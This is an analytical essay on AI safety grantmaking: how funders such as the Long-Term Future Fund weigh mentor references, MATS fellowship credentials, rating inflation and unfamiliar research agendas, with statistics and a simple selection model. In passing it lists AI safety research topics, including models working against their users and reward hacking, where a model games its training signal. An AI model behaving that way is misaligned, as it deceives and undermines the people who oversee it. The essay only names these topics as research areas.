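Recordings of the discussions help explain the disagreements. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one of them did not know about relevant earlier work. A second referee is a good way to catch a misreading. To correct a mistaken expectation about a technique, the second referee needs to come from outside the group that shares that expectation.

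AI models cannot yet provide that second opinion reliably. In August 2026, the best model on TASTE, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs. The others scored as low as 41%, and none did clearly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in reverse order.

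All of this evidence concerns short, AI-written proposals for empirical research. The benchmark does not measure whether experts agree in their judgements of people they have supervised for months, which are the judgements a mentor is best placed to make.

### Generous mentors and free collaborators

The formula assumes that a mentor's errors average out to zero, but mentors probably err on the generous side. Their average rating of MATS fellows was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of four cohorts, so a 7 was slightly below average. Mentors in one cohort also rated how much they wanted each research project to continue, where a 5 meant they were undecided and a 10 meant they would be very disappointed if it stopped. They gave 46% of the projects a 9 or 10. Perhaps nearly half the projects were that good, but one commenter suspected grade inflation.

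Consistent exaggeration does little harm if the grantmaker knows about it. If a mentor always adds one point, a score of 3.5 means 2.5, and the estimate in the worked case becomes 2.0. A mentor who gives everybody 3.5 is a bigger problem, because the score contains no information about this applicant and the estimate should stay at 1.5. It may help to ask where the applicant ranks among the last ten people the mentor supervised, since even a very generous mentor cannot rank all ten first.

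Mentors can also gain from the grant. If a fund pays someone to spend a year on a mentor's agenda, the mentor gets a collaborator without having to find the salary. David Reber's small grant to demonstrate Michael Cohen's idea, with Cohen's backing, followed this pattern. There is no sign that Cohen exaggerated, but a mentor in that position would naturally find the project exciting, and might do so even if the applicant were only adequate.

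However, few busy researchers would want to spend an hour a week supervising someone they thought was hopeless, so an offer of regular meetings is better evidence than praise alone. It still isn't conclusive, because an hour a week is a small commitment in return for a year of someone else's work.

Under the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 procedure, a manager with a possible conflict of interest described it in the shared voting spreadsheet, and the other managers considered whether that person should withdraw from the vote. Any manager could veto a grant. If a conflicted manager's vote had affected the decision, the fund disclosed the conflict in its public write-up, and sometimes a less involved colleague added a separate assessment. Evan Hubinger followed the same principle when he withdrew from the vote on Adam Shimi's grant.

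An outside mentor doesn't vote on the grant, so they can't recuse themselves. They usually have a conflict of interest because they know the applicant well, so excluding everyone with a stake would leave the grantmaker with people who know very little. It seems better to ask what the mentor would gain from the grant, and then find someone who has seen the applicant's work and would gain nothing.

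### Money within a social circle

Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, recalled that busy colleagues relied heavily on personal networks. Kagan left because of other duties after the collapse of FTX, but chose not to return partly out of scepticism about a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision. Kagan wrote that managers had a fair amount of power but very little time, training or support.

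Even if every referee is honest, the fund could still make poor grants, because the applicant, the mentor and the grantmaker might all have absorbed the same ideas about what good research looks like. In the formula, r would then be high between the referee and the grantmaker as well as between referees. When the grantmaker shares the mentor's blind spot, the mentor's agreement feels like confirmation but adds little evidence.

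Kagan wanted the fund to hire full-time managers from a wider pool, even if they had less expertise, and to give them more structure and support. These managers would have more time to look beyond people they knew, but with less expertise they would find it harder to judge technical proposals themselves, so they might rely on references even more. It is not obvious which effect would be larger.

Some overlap between referees is also unavoidable in a small field, because two people who can both assess an unusual alignment proposal have probably met. A grantmaker who insisted on unconnected referees might find only people who did not understand the work.

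### Why it is still worth asking

Praise is only part of what a grantmaker can learn from a reference. In the 2023 post *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Zhang warned that other grantmakers sometimes have a reason for not funding a fairly well-known project. Adverse selection here means that the applications still unfunded are worse than they appear, because better-informed funders have already picked out the good ones.

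The effect can be large. In a hypothetical pool of 100 applications that look equally promising on paper, ten hide a serious problem, such as an applicant who misused an earlier grant. A well-connected funder knows about all ten and rejects them, but funds 60% of the other 90. That leaves 36 sound applications and the ten bad ones. A second funder who sees only the proposals would then face a 22% chance that any given application hides a problem, up from 10%.

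Now suppose the second funder calls people who have worked with each applicant, and the calls uncover seven of the ten problems without raising any false alarms. That leaves 39 applications, of which three (about 8%) are bad. The numbers are invented, but a short call can be worth making even if the referees' opinions of the research are nearly useless.

Proposals will rarely mention this sort of problem, and grantmakers are reluctant to discuss it openly. In the fund's September 2023 question session, which Zhang hosted, one manager doubted that it was prudent to discuss specific organisations publicly as potential grantees. The same manager hesitated to recommend funding any organisation whose leaders seemed substantially more likely than average to be dangerous to the people around them, and expected to withdraw from judging one group because of a small conflict of interest.

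A private warning often deserves more weight than private praise, because the referee has less to gain from giving it and may be risking a friendship. But applicants choose referees who like them, so to hear a warning the grantmaker usually has to contact someone the applicant did not name and promise confidentiality. This makes the warning hard to check, because the applicant may never get to hear it and respond. The referee may also be a rival or a former friend. Several warnings can also come from one source. If three people in the same circle are uneasy about an applicant, the grantmaker should ask what each of them saw personally, because all three may be repeating one person's account of one argument.

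## Completing a fellowship as a credential

A grantmaker can also mistake one mentor's praise for several separate recommendations. Someone who finishes MATS and applies for a grant can cite their admission to the programme, a high rating, an extension and a reference, all of which may reflect the same mentor's opinion.

### How one mentor's opinion gets counted four times

MATS picks its mentors first and then largely lets them pick their own fellows. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues) describes a cohort of 60 fellows and 15 mentors. MATS accepted about 15% of the 461 applicants, but individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 31%, and one mentor took nobody because no applicant met their standards. In the next cohort, winter 2023–24, the range was 2.6% to 33%. Mentors also set different tests. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind,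 asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem, took 30 of them into a month of remote training and kept ten for the main programme. Another mentor asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system. A grantmaker who sees MATS on a CV should therefore ask who the mentor was.

Mentors have reason to choose fellows carefully. In winter 2023–24, 95% of them said an extra fellow would take time away from their own projects. But they sometimes knew the applicants. One mentor who was friends with an applicant scored all the applicants on a spreadsheet to avoid a conflict of interest, and later complained that this took a lot of time for little benefit.

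The mentor then supervises the work. The median fellow that winter reported two hours of contact a week, or about twenty hours over ten weeks. Some got much less, including one remote fellow who towards the end had one 20-to-30-minute meeting a week and mostly used it to give updates. In summer 2023, around half of fellows said their mentor discussed only the high-level side of the project. Such a mentor can tell a grantmaker whether the fellow has good ideas, but perhaps not whether the fellow ran experiments carefully.

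MATS also asks mentors to rate their fellows. In winter 2023–24 it did this halfway through the program, when a typical mentor had spent perhaps ten hours with each fellow. In one question, MATS asked mentors how strongly they believed that the fellow should receive further support "from MATS/grantmakers", so the answer was effectively an endorsement. The average rating was 8.1 out of 10. The mentor's backing then helped decide whether the fellow got an extension, and the fellow could name the same mentor as a referee when applying for grants.

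In the worked case from the previous section, one mentor's score of 3.5, with a typical error of 1, raised the grantmaker's estimate from 1.5 to 2.5. If the grantmaker treats admission, rating, extension and reference as four independent scores of 3.5, the estimate rises to 3.1 and passes the LTFF's August 2023 bar of 2.9. If all four reflect one opinion, the estimate should stay at 2.5 and the application should fail.

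This slightly undervalues the mentor's opinion, because the mentor knows much more at the end than at the start. Four independent opinions with a typical error of 1 are as informative as one opinion with a typical error of 0.5. If ten weeks of supervision halves the mentor's error, which nobody has measured, the final reference alone justifies an estimate of 3.1, and the grantmaker can ignore the other three opinions.

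Completing a MATS fellowship also reflects assessments made by others besides the mentor. MATS asked advisers to rate prospective mentors and used the ratings to decide how many fellows each should get, although in one round it also admitted a late candidate who was very prominent in the field. These ratings are evidence about how far to trust a mentor's judgement. In summer 2026, MATS also reviewed fellowship applications centrally for the first time. AI systems scored applicants' materials, and only about 600 people went on to apply to particular mentors, so those accepted had passed a screen that their mentor did not run. Some other programmes let applicants lead their own projects, so their graduates' credentials depend less on one mentor.

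A research manager at MATS might also make a good referee. Rocket and colleagues noticed that fellows had a reason to hide problems from mentors, who evaluated them for MATS and possibly for outside grantmakers. In summer 2023, MATS offered fellows coaches who didn't share what they heard with mentors. The next winter, it mostly replaced the coaches with research managers, who met fellows every week and reported on their progress to mentors. A research manager has watched the fellow throughout the program and doesn't gain a collaborator if the fellow gets a grant. But research managers may be less able than mentors to judge the research, and 40% of mentors with a research manager suggested that theirs could use more research experience.

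### What an 8 out of 10 means

The high ratings for continuing a project, mentioned in the previous section, came from the summer 2023 cohort. Mentors gave 18% of projects a 10 and 28% a 9. MATS published this breakdown after a reader objected to its headline figure that 94% of fellows had scored at least 7. MATS also corrected the original chart, which had cut off the 10s.

The breakdown fits the retrospective, in which Rocket and colleagues report an average of 8.1 and a net promoter score of 38. The net promoter score is the percentage of 9s and 10s minus the percentage of scores of 6 or below. Subtracting 6% from 46% gives 40, which is close enough to 38 for rounded figures.

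A MATS mentor told the same reader that they had given many 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. If other mentors gave 9s freely, this mentor's fellows would have looked worse on paper than equally good fellows with other mentors. Rocket and colleagues warn that each mentor had their own standards. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that programmes should standardise mentor evaluations. Standardisation would at least give every mentor the same questions, although strict and lenient mentors could still answer them differently.

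More specific predictions might be better, because a grantmaker can check them later. In winter 2023–24, mentors judged that 43 of 56 fellows (77%) could produce a first-author paper at a top conference within a year if they wanted to. They thought 23 could get an offer from an AI company's safety team and nine could found a research organisation. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025, seven of the ten respondents from that cohort and its extension reported a paper at a top conference. This is encouraging, but ten self-selected respondents are far too few to test the mentors' judgement, and the survey question was not limited to first-author papers or to the first year.

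### Extensions and outside grants

After the main programme, fellows can apply for an extension to continue their project with less supervision. In 2023 and 2024, MATS based its decisions mainly on the mentor's endorsement, the grade for a written research plan, and whether the fellow had already secured outside funding. It accepted 25 of 33 applicants from the summer 2023 cohort. From the winter cohort it accepted 36 of 50, with a few decisions still pending.

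MATS treated outside funding, typically from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy, as an external evaluation of the fellow's research. But the LTFF's managers gave some weight to mentors' endorsements. If the LTFF makes a grant because of a mentor's praise, and MATS offers an extension because of the grant, a later funder sees two more achievements on the CV without learning much more about the research.

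These organisations were closely connected. The LTFF's $316,000 grant helped pay for MATS in 2022, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for the winter 2023–24 cohort. Thomas Larsen, an LTFF grantmaker, ran workshops for both cohorts on how the fund made decisions, and by the second cohort, MATS had designed its research plan around the fund's application form. Helping applicants understand a funder is legitimate and probably saved everyone time, but it meant that an LTFF grant was not a fully independent check on MATS's judgement.

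The research plan grade was more independent, because a staff member and seven alumni marked the plans in summer 2023. But some mentors told fellows to prioritise their research over the plan, and some fellows neglected the plan because they already had funding. If this continued, it could help explain why plan grades were only weakly related to mentors' ratings in later cohorts.

The timetable may also have made mentors more important. The summer 2023 programme ended on 1 September and the extension began 17 days later, on 18 September. The gap was the same length the following spring. The LTFF's median response time was then about a month, so a fellow who wanted to avoid a break had to apply before finishing the project. The fund would often have been judging unfinished research, and the mentor was one of the few people who could say how it was going.

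The 2023 extensions lasted about four months. According to Longterm Wiki, selected fellows can now continue for six to twelve months, so each extension takes much more time and money.

### MATS fellows at the LTFF

The LTFF said it was short of money partly because so many MATS participants applied in 2023 to continue their research. During the September 2023 question session that Zhang hosted, a member of the public quoted the fund as saying that these applications were highly time-sensitive and "of higher-than-usual quality". A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought that Open Philanthropy might also fund some of these fellows.

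In the next cohort, winter 2023–24, 30 of the 42 fellows who applied to the LTFF to pay for an extension were successful (71%). That is about three times the fund's overall rate of 23.7% for applications it fully evaluated between May 2023 and March 2024, although the periods do not match exactly.

The credential doesn't necessarily explain all of that. The fellows had already passed a selection process that rejected 85% of applicants. They also had a project under way, a plan that alumni had critiqued and a mentor who would usually stay involved. A grantmaker who had never heard of MATS might have liked many of these applications too.

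In MATS's surveys, fellows reported becoming more confident about applying for grants. At the start of the winter programme, 69% felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident or very confident. Grant writing became the least common career obstacle they reported. But funding became a more common obstacle over the same ten weeks, ending second to publication record, whereas in summer 2023 it had become less common.

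MATS suggested that fewer mentors had hired their fellows straight after the winter programme. It also pointed out that fellows arrive with a stipend and may not worry about money until the stipend is about to run out. The LTFF's rising bar for grants is another plausible cause. Better proposals help a fellow compete with other applicants, but they don't increase the fund's budget. At the end of the programme, one fellow still listed letters of recommendation and connections with senior researchers as an obstacle.

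The fund's public grants data give a rough idea of how often a programme or mentor was part of the case for a grant. In a sample of 48 LTFF grants from the second and third quarters of 2023, 33 paid for technical AI safety research or training, a count that excludes governance, biosecurity, events, videos and grants whose subject is unclear. Seven of the 33 (21%), worth about $182,000 of the roughly $1.03 million total, mention a fellowship, a similar programme or a mentor in their one-line descriptions. Five are MATS extensions, including $35,300 for Hoagy Cunningham's sparse autoencoder project. One paid for a project at AI Safety Camp, another research programme, and one for interpretability research under David Bau, a professor.

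Six of the seven were among the eleven technical grants made in the third quarter, and the other was one of 22 in the second. This fits the wave of MATS applications that summer, although the sample is small and omits some grants from the period.

The true share is probably higher than 21%, because a one-line description has little room for a mentor's name. Alexander Turner, a MATS mentor that summer, received two of the other grants, but neither description mentions the programme. The count also excludes borderline cases, such as $70,000 for someone to learn interpretability by following Nanda's curriculum, which is not a mentor. The data list only successful applications, so they cannot show whether naming a mentor helped.

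### More fellows and harder entry

MATS has since become much larger and more selective. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* counts 2,203 applications for summer 2026. Mentors ranked 189 of these, and 126 led to offers. That is 5.7% of applications, compared with about 15% in 2023. MATS then added an autumn cohort, scheduled for 28 September to 4 December 2026, as part of a move to three cohorts a year. With around 120 fellows per cohort, MATS could produce about 360 a year. The credential is harder to get than in 2023, but grantmakers will also see it more often, and it cannot help them choose between two applicants who both have it.

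MATS alumni seem to do well. In its autumn 2026 announcement, the programme said it had supported more than 500 researchers. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% were working directly on AI safety or security and 10% had co-founded active AI safety startups. These figures come from the programme's own advertisement for new applicants.

The alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 has more detail. This table combines each cohort with its extension.

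| Cohort | Respondents | Published since MATS | Funded since MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 7 (70%) | 9 (90%) |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | 10 (100%) | 9 (90%) |
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 17 (74%) | 15 (65%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 22 (73%) | 9 (30%) |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 12 (36%) | 7 (21%) |

The steep fall in funding may partly be because MATS surveyed the summer 2025 fellows when they had barely finished. Some of the others may have taken jobs and not needed a grant. MATS also counted a blank answer as no funding. But alumni who are doing well are probably more likely to answer, so the early figures may be too high.

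### Selection, training or the label

These results have three possible explanations, and all three could be true at once. MATS may choose people who would have succeeded anyway, it may make them better researchers, or its name and its mentors' references may bring fellows opportunities regardless of what they learned. The first two give grantmakers good reason to trust the credential, since either way the applicant is likely to be good. The third is a reason for caution. A fellow who gets a grant because of the credential has a paid year in which to publish, and those publications then make the credential look like an accurate sign of ability.

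Selection must account for some of the success. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, 37% of fellows expected that without MATS they would have been doing alignment research that winter anyway, mostly without a mentor. But MATS may not be selecting for quite the right things. Across three cohorts, MATS found that scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Coding ability may still matter, because 40% of accepted fellows in winter 2023–24 had a perfect score and the test couldn't distinguish between them.

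The evidence that MATS trains fellows comes mostly from their own reports. That winter they rated themselves on a ten-point scale before and after the programme. Their average rating rose by 1.53 points for technical skill, 1.93 for knowledge of the field and 1.35 for research taste, meaning their judgement about what to work on. There was no comparison group, and fellows might also have improved by spending ten weeks on research without MATS. Training may also steer fellows towards their mentors' subjects. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* charts the topics offered at four programmes.

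Alumni credit MATS with several kinds of help. In the 2025 survey, 32 said it had improved their research or technical skill, 30 named a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey's written summary ranks résumés and connections above skill, although more alumni named skill than either. Résumés and references together received 51 mentions, so the credential clearly matters to alumni, even if some people named both. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has said that Apollo almost certainly would not have existed without MATS, but this could equally be due to training, connections or the credential.

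Better data could separate these explanations. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* describes a tracker of alumni publications with 584 entries from five cohorts, but MATS would also need to track applicants it turned away. The 63 applicants on the summer 2026 waiting list are an obvious comparison group, since mentors thought them good enough to rank. If the waitlisted applicants published nearly as much as the fellows, selection would explain most of the fellows' success.

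One cohort would not be enough. If about half of each group went on to publish, comparing 126 people with 63 would reliably detect only a gap of about 22 percentage points or more. Three cohorts of the same size would lower that threshold to about 12 points. The waitlisted applicants also ranked lower to begin with, so selection would account for some of any gap. Choosing at random among applicants a mentor considers equally good would solve that problem, but mentors might hate it.

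Even a lottery for places wouldn't separate the effect of the training from that of the credential, because the winners would get both. To measure the training alone, MATS could give fellows comparable research exercises at the start and end of the fellowship, and have markers grade them without knowing when each was done. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would need to do the same exercises, to show how much people improve without the fellowship.

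Funders could test how much the credential affects scores by hiding the names of programmes and mentors from one group of grantmakers, showing them to another, and comparing the scores the two groups give the same applications. If fellows scored lower with the names hidden, the grantmakers who saw the names must have been relying on the credential. To find out whether they were right to rely on it, funders would also have to make some grants based on the hidden-name scores and see how the research turned out.

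## Whether endorsement favours known research agendas

Most MATS fellows spend the programme on a subject close to their mentor's work. If grantmakers trust those fellows more than strangers, funding will tend to go to subjects that mentors already study. Someone who proposes a direction that no established researcher is pursuing could then struggle to get funded, even if nobody involved dislikes new ideas.

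### How an unfamiliar proposal ends up with weaker evidence

The argument that endorsement favours known research agendas starts with whom mentors choose and what those people then work on. MATS groups its mentors into streams, each with a shared research agenda, and MATS's *Summer 2026* describes how the streams pick projects. In one stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and fellows decide how to pursue it. A mentor in AI control, which studies how to get useful work safely from AI systems that might be working against their users, proposes several projects by default but also listens to pitches. In a large combined stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. Fellows can pitch ideas there too, but projects usually come from senior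 researchers.

MATS's screening also rewarded experience close to the mentors' subjects. According to MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026), research skills made up half of an applicant's overall score for empirical research. MATS multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they applied to, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. Someone from a distant field could therefore lose up to a fifth of the maximum total before any mentor considered them. The mentors then chose for fit as well. Maths ability was the best predictor of which applicants interpretability mentors ranked, while mentors in control and oversight put more weight on software engineering and soft skills.

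This makes sense when a fellow has ten weeks to produce something. It also penalises unfamiliar experience, which isn't quite the same as penalising unfamiliar ideas. For example, a physicist with no background in AI might want to do ordinary interpretability research.

Mentors are best at judging proposals close to their own work. An interpretability researcher knows which experiments people have already tried, how long they take and which results tend to fail under further testing. The same person may be little better than any other clever reader at judging a new mathematical theory of cooperation. Even on ordinary empirical proposals, the safety researchers in the TASTE study agreed with each other only about half the time.

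Grantmakers who are short of time defer to a mentor's endorsement. In the September 2023 question session that Zhang hosted, one LTFF manager admitted that, "somewhat embarrassingly", the managers had recently had little time to discuss grants with each other because of the applications they had to handle. A manager who only partly understood an unusual proposal would have had few chances to discuss it with a colleague who understood the rest.

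So the grantmaker has a reference from someone who understands the project when the agenda is known, but only their own quick reading when it is new. An applicant with a new agenda may also lack basic evidence that the niche is worth working on. According to another answer in that session, projects that would compete with existing ones are welcome, because an existing project usually means its niche is worth working on. That inference is reasonable, but grantmakers can't make it about a niche that is still empty.

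A question about metaphilosophy in the same session illustrated the problem. Metaphilosophy studies what philosophy is and how it makes progress, and the questioner, a member of the public, thought it might matter for making AI systems philosophically competent. A manager found the subject interesting but was confused about how anyone could tell whether a researcher was making substantive progress. The questioner replied that a grantmaker could use their own philosophical judgement, defer to other people's, or do both. The manager did not recall seeing any application on the subject.

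However, an endorser can vouch for a researcher without fully understanding the proposal. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda was about as hard to assess as any the LTFF funded, and positive references still helped to win it a grant. The argument that endorsement favours known agendas is therefore strongest for new agendas proposed by people who are themselves unknown.

### How many applicants would clear the bar

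A simple model gives an idea of how large the disadvantage could be. Suppose applicants' true quality averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the funding bar sits at 1. The grantmaker sees each applicant's quality plus a random error, and pulls that impression back towards the average using the weighting formula for references. If quality has standard deviation t and the error has standard deviation s, the share of applicants whose estimated quality clears a bar b points above their average is

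P(Z > b√(t² + s²) / t²)

where Z follows the standard normal distribution.

If the error is 0.5 for people extending a known agenda, they have to look 1.12 standard deviations better than average, and about 13% do. If the error is 2 for originators, they have to look 2.24 standard deviations better, and about 1.3% do. Yet the two groups are equally good, with 16% of each truly above the bar.

| | Spread of quality (t) | Error (s) | Truly above the bar | Funded | Share of the good applicants funded |
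|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known agenda | 1 | 0.5 | 16% | 13% | 64% |
| Originators, same spread | 1 | 2 | 16% | 1.3% | 5% |
| Originators, wider spread | 2 | 2 | 31% | 24% | 54% |
| Originators, wider spread, average of −1 | 2 | 2 | 16% | 8% | 33% |

The grantmaker in the second row is being fair and reasonable. Someone who can barely tell good applicants from bad ones should assume that most are about average, and the average applicant isn't worth funding. Funding more of these proposals at random would waste money, but finding out more about them could be very worthwhile. If each of these originators had one referee with a typical error of 1, unrelated to the grantmaker's own, about 9% would clear the bar, so a sponsor could multiply an originator's chances by seven without any improvement in the research.

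The result reverses in the third row, where originators' quality has a standard deviation of 2. About 24% of them clear the bar, nearly twice the share for the known agenda. A proposal that looks brilliant is more likely to be brilliant in this case, so the grantmaker can give a strong impression more weight. With an error of 2, the two groups do equally well when originators' standard deviation is about 1.5.

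Nobody has measured how widely originators vary in quality. There is a decent argument that they vary a lot, because researchers on a known agenda have had time to drop its worst ideas and may have already made its easiest discoveries, while an originator could waste the whole year or open up a new field. However, the successes are easier to remember than the failures.

The grantmaker also has to know that the spread is wide. If originators have a standard deviation of 2 but the grantmaker assumes 1, as for everybody else, the grantmaker will discount strong impressions too heavily and fund about 4% of originators instead of 24%. This seems like an easy mistake, since a grantmaker who has seen few unusual proposals has little basis for estimating how much they vary.

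A higher funding bar also puts originators at a greater relative disadvantage. In the earlier example where both groups have the same spread, a bar of 0.5 would let through 29% of applicants from the known agenda and 13% of originators, or about two to one. At a bar of 1 the ratio is about ten to one, and at 1.5 it is more than a hundred to one. When the LTFF raised its bar in 2022 and 2023, the applicants its managers found hardest to judge may have suffered most. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, other funders were working out by August 2026 how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. If that money lowers funding bars, originators should receive a larger share of grants even if grantmakers get no better at judging their work.

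### What mentored researchers work on

Fellows' research is concentrated in a few areas, as we would expect if mentors steer fellows towards their own subjects. In winter 2023–24, 52% of MATS fellows' final presentations featured interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

MATS thought its share of interpretability research was too high. It wanted to support a variety of research agendas, and worried that a programme of about 60 fellows could steer a field that then had roughly 500 technical researchers. When it chose mentors, it considered whether an agenda might lead to a new paradigm, but also what trusted experts thought of the mentor and the agenda. For winter 2025, MATS deliberately reduced the share of interpretability and took on more work in oversight, control and evaluations, which test what AI models can do or tend to do.

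MATS set up an independent advisory board to help choose mentors, as part of what it called a "chain of trust". Eighty-seven prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, and MATS took around 40 mentors and 80 fellows. The board is a sensible way to keep out poor mentors, but it also means that a mentor with an unusual agenda has to convince senior people before any fellow can work on it.

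By summer 2026, the mix looked quite different. MATS's May 2026 analysis sorted 34 empirical streams by subject, with one stream in two groups:

| Subject | Streams | Applicants | Applicants ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 (6.8%) |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 699 | 60 (8.6%) |
| AI control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 (9.4%) |
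| Security | 2 | 142 | 4 (2.8%) |
| Other | 1 | 178 | 4 (2.2%) |

Interpretability's share had fallen to about a quarter, although streams and presentations aren't quite comparable, and the count leaves out Neel Nanda's interpretability stream. Thirty-one of the 34 streams were still in the three largest groups. MATS had moved fellows from one recognised subject to others, which suggests that the choice of mentors strongly influences what fellows study.

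Applicants outside the main subjects seem to have had fewer streams to apply to, which may explain why their odds looked much worse. There was only one "other" stream, and it ranked four people, while the interpretability streams ranked about five each, so there is no clear sign that its mentors were pickier.

The projects from early 2026 give a similar impression. MATS had 87 fellows in that cohort, and its selected talks included three on recognised problems: drawing out hidden behaviours in language models, uncovering misaligned models by fine-tuning them, and reducing reward hacking, where a model games its training signal. MATS also has mentors in theory and policy, and it added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations for autumn 2026, so its range is wider than the empirical streams suggest.

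Broad subjects are a crude measure of originality, because somebody in an interpretability stream might have a completely new idea about how to do interpretability. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists miscellaneous technical research among the three largest categories of technical AI safety work, alongside interpretability and the safety of language models. That category may be large because the research is varied or because the classification had too few labels.

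Reviews of the field may also miss early and hard-to-explain ideas. Arb Research tried to include them in its 2025 survey of the field's agendas, but conceded that it mostly captured problems on which someone could already write a paper.

Over a longer period, the field has moved away from the speculative work it began with. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) uses a hand-collected list of 323 events, such as the founding of organisations, major papers and grants. Foundations and strategy, a group that includes philosophy and the mathematical theory of agents, made up 67% of events from 2005 to 2013 but only 6% from 2024 to 2026, when technical safety made up about 60%. The direction of this change is hard to doubt, although the early figure rests on only nine events and the later years have more detailed records.

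Endorsement may not have caused this. Once powerful language models existed, researchers could run experiments on them, and many would have switched subjects whoever wrote their references. Grants alone don't explain the growth of interpretability either. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, while a narrow search for papers on the subject finds 34 in 2020 and 657 in 2025. Much of that work took place inside AI companies, where researchers draw salaries. New organisations also kept appearing, including a record 24 in 2024, although many specialised in subjects such as interpretability, AI security and monitoring models' reasoning.

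In AE Studio's 2024 *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers generally did not think that existing agendas covered the space of plausible approaches well. AE Studio now argues that talent and funding concentrate on "a handful of consensus agendas". It has an interest in that conclusion because it presents its own research as advancing neglected approaches. The survey is better evidence, although the respondents may disagree about what is missing.

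### What grantmakers said about strange ideas

In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) described itself as trying to be "very willing to fund weird things" that its grantmakers believed, on their inside views, to be really impactful. A weird proposal qualified if a grantmaker understood it well enough to become excited about it, so this willingness did little for proposals that nobody at the fund could follow.

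Some of the fictional grants in the same account support the claim. With a budget of $1 million over six months, the fund would have paid $120,000 for someone with a machine-learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability. It would also have paid $32,000 for a former research manager to recover from repetitive strain injury and explore independent research, possibly on whether digital minds could have experiences. Neither description mentions a sponsor. An $85,000 grant for a computer science PhD to move into agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents, ranked lower, at the $7.5 million budget level. Agent foundations had become unfashionable, but the applicant had also spent an earlier grant without substantial results, which could easily explain the low ranking.

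Caleb Parikh was less optimistic when closing the fund. Parikh attributed grantmakers' trouble with overlooked or "low status" ideas to a lack of "deep" models, which they rarely have in any area without many years of experience. In the model above, this means a large error for those ideas. Low status could also make a manager hesitate to champion a proposal they understand well, because colleagues would think it silly.

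Parikh also argued that full-time grantmakers find it hard to change course because they have past commitments to the community and must seek out information that a working researcher would run into anyway. Parikh thought that spending billions well depended more on people in AI safety getting better at noticing underrated considerations and acting on them than on having more hours to evaluate proposals.

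The LTFF's reliance on part-time practitioners should have reduced the error, but unevenly. Someone who has spent ten years on one approach to alignment may be no better than a generalist at judging an idea from a different tradition, and may be worse if they have spent that time arguing that the other tradition is mistaken. A fund of practitioners is therefore good at finding overlooked ideas near its members' specialities, so whom it recruits strongly affects which ideas it finds.

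In 2023 one LTFF manager wanted the fund's next chair to be good at alignment research, though not necessarily one of the field's best researchers, and able to gain a broad understanding of what was going on quickly. The manager worried that mediocre scientists, or people with no technical background, would otherwise set the research agenda by accident. For someone starting a new research direction, breadth is probably more useful than specialisation, because nobody can specialise in a direction that doesn't exist yet.

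### Reasons to want a sponsor anyway

Many proposals are unfamiliar because they are bad. An idea may have no senior supporters because several senior people looked at it years ago and found a flaw. LTFF managers found it concerning when applicants did not know about earlier work in their area, and someone working alone is more likely to miss that work. A lack of endorsements is therefore some evidence against a proposal, provided that the applicant had a fair chance to ask for them.

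In the fourth row of the table, the average originator is a full point worse than the average applicant with a known agenda, but originators vary enough that 16% of each group are truly above the bar. The grantmaker funds 8% of the originators, compared with 13% of the others, and rejects two thirds of the originators who are above the bar. So funders can be right to reject most strange proposals and still reject too many of the good ones.

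Isolation is a stronger reason to prefer people with mentors. Ryan Kidd, co-director of the mentoring programme MATS, argues that becoming a researcher takes a long time, has a high drop-out rate and often requires an apprenticeship, because experienced researchers know things they can't easily write down. He also thinks independent research is a worse option for many of the capable people MATS rejects. Someone in Kidd's position would be expected to value mentoring, but Adam Gleave's high bar for long-term independent grants at the LTFF reflected a similar concern.

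If Kidd is right, an originator with no mentor is likely to produce less from the same idea, so a lower score is correct. But this argument is about supervision, and the supervisor doesn't need to share the originator's agenda. Someone from a neighbouring field could notice that an originator has been stuck for two months or that a proof has a gap. A funder who likes the idea but worries about isolation could help find such a supervisor before rejecting the application.

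Endorsed researchers can also change direction later and start new lines of work. MATS aims to give fellows more independence as the programme goes on, and says it accepted roughly 80% of those who applied for its funded extension in recent cohorts. Marius Hobbhahn went on to run Apollo Research after MATS. Apollo started in 2023, when evaluating AI for dangerous behaviour was still a new field. One mentor credited an early MATS cohort with the whole line of work on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations.

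Researchers who start an agenda can later sponsor others who work on it. Kosoy, for example, went on to mentor at MATS and hired a researcher from the programme to work on the learning-theoretic agenda. By then the agenda was recognised, but it existed partly because funders had backed it when few people could assess it.

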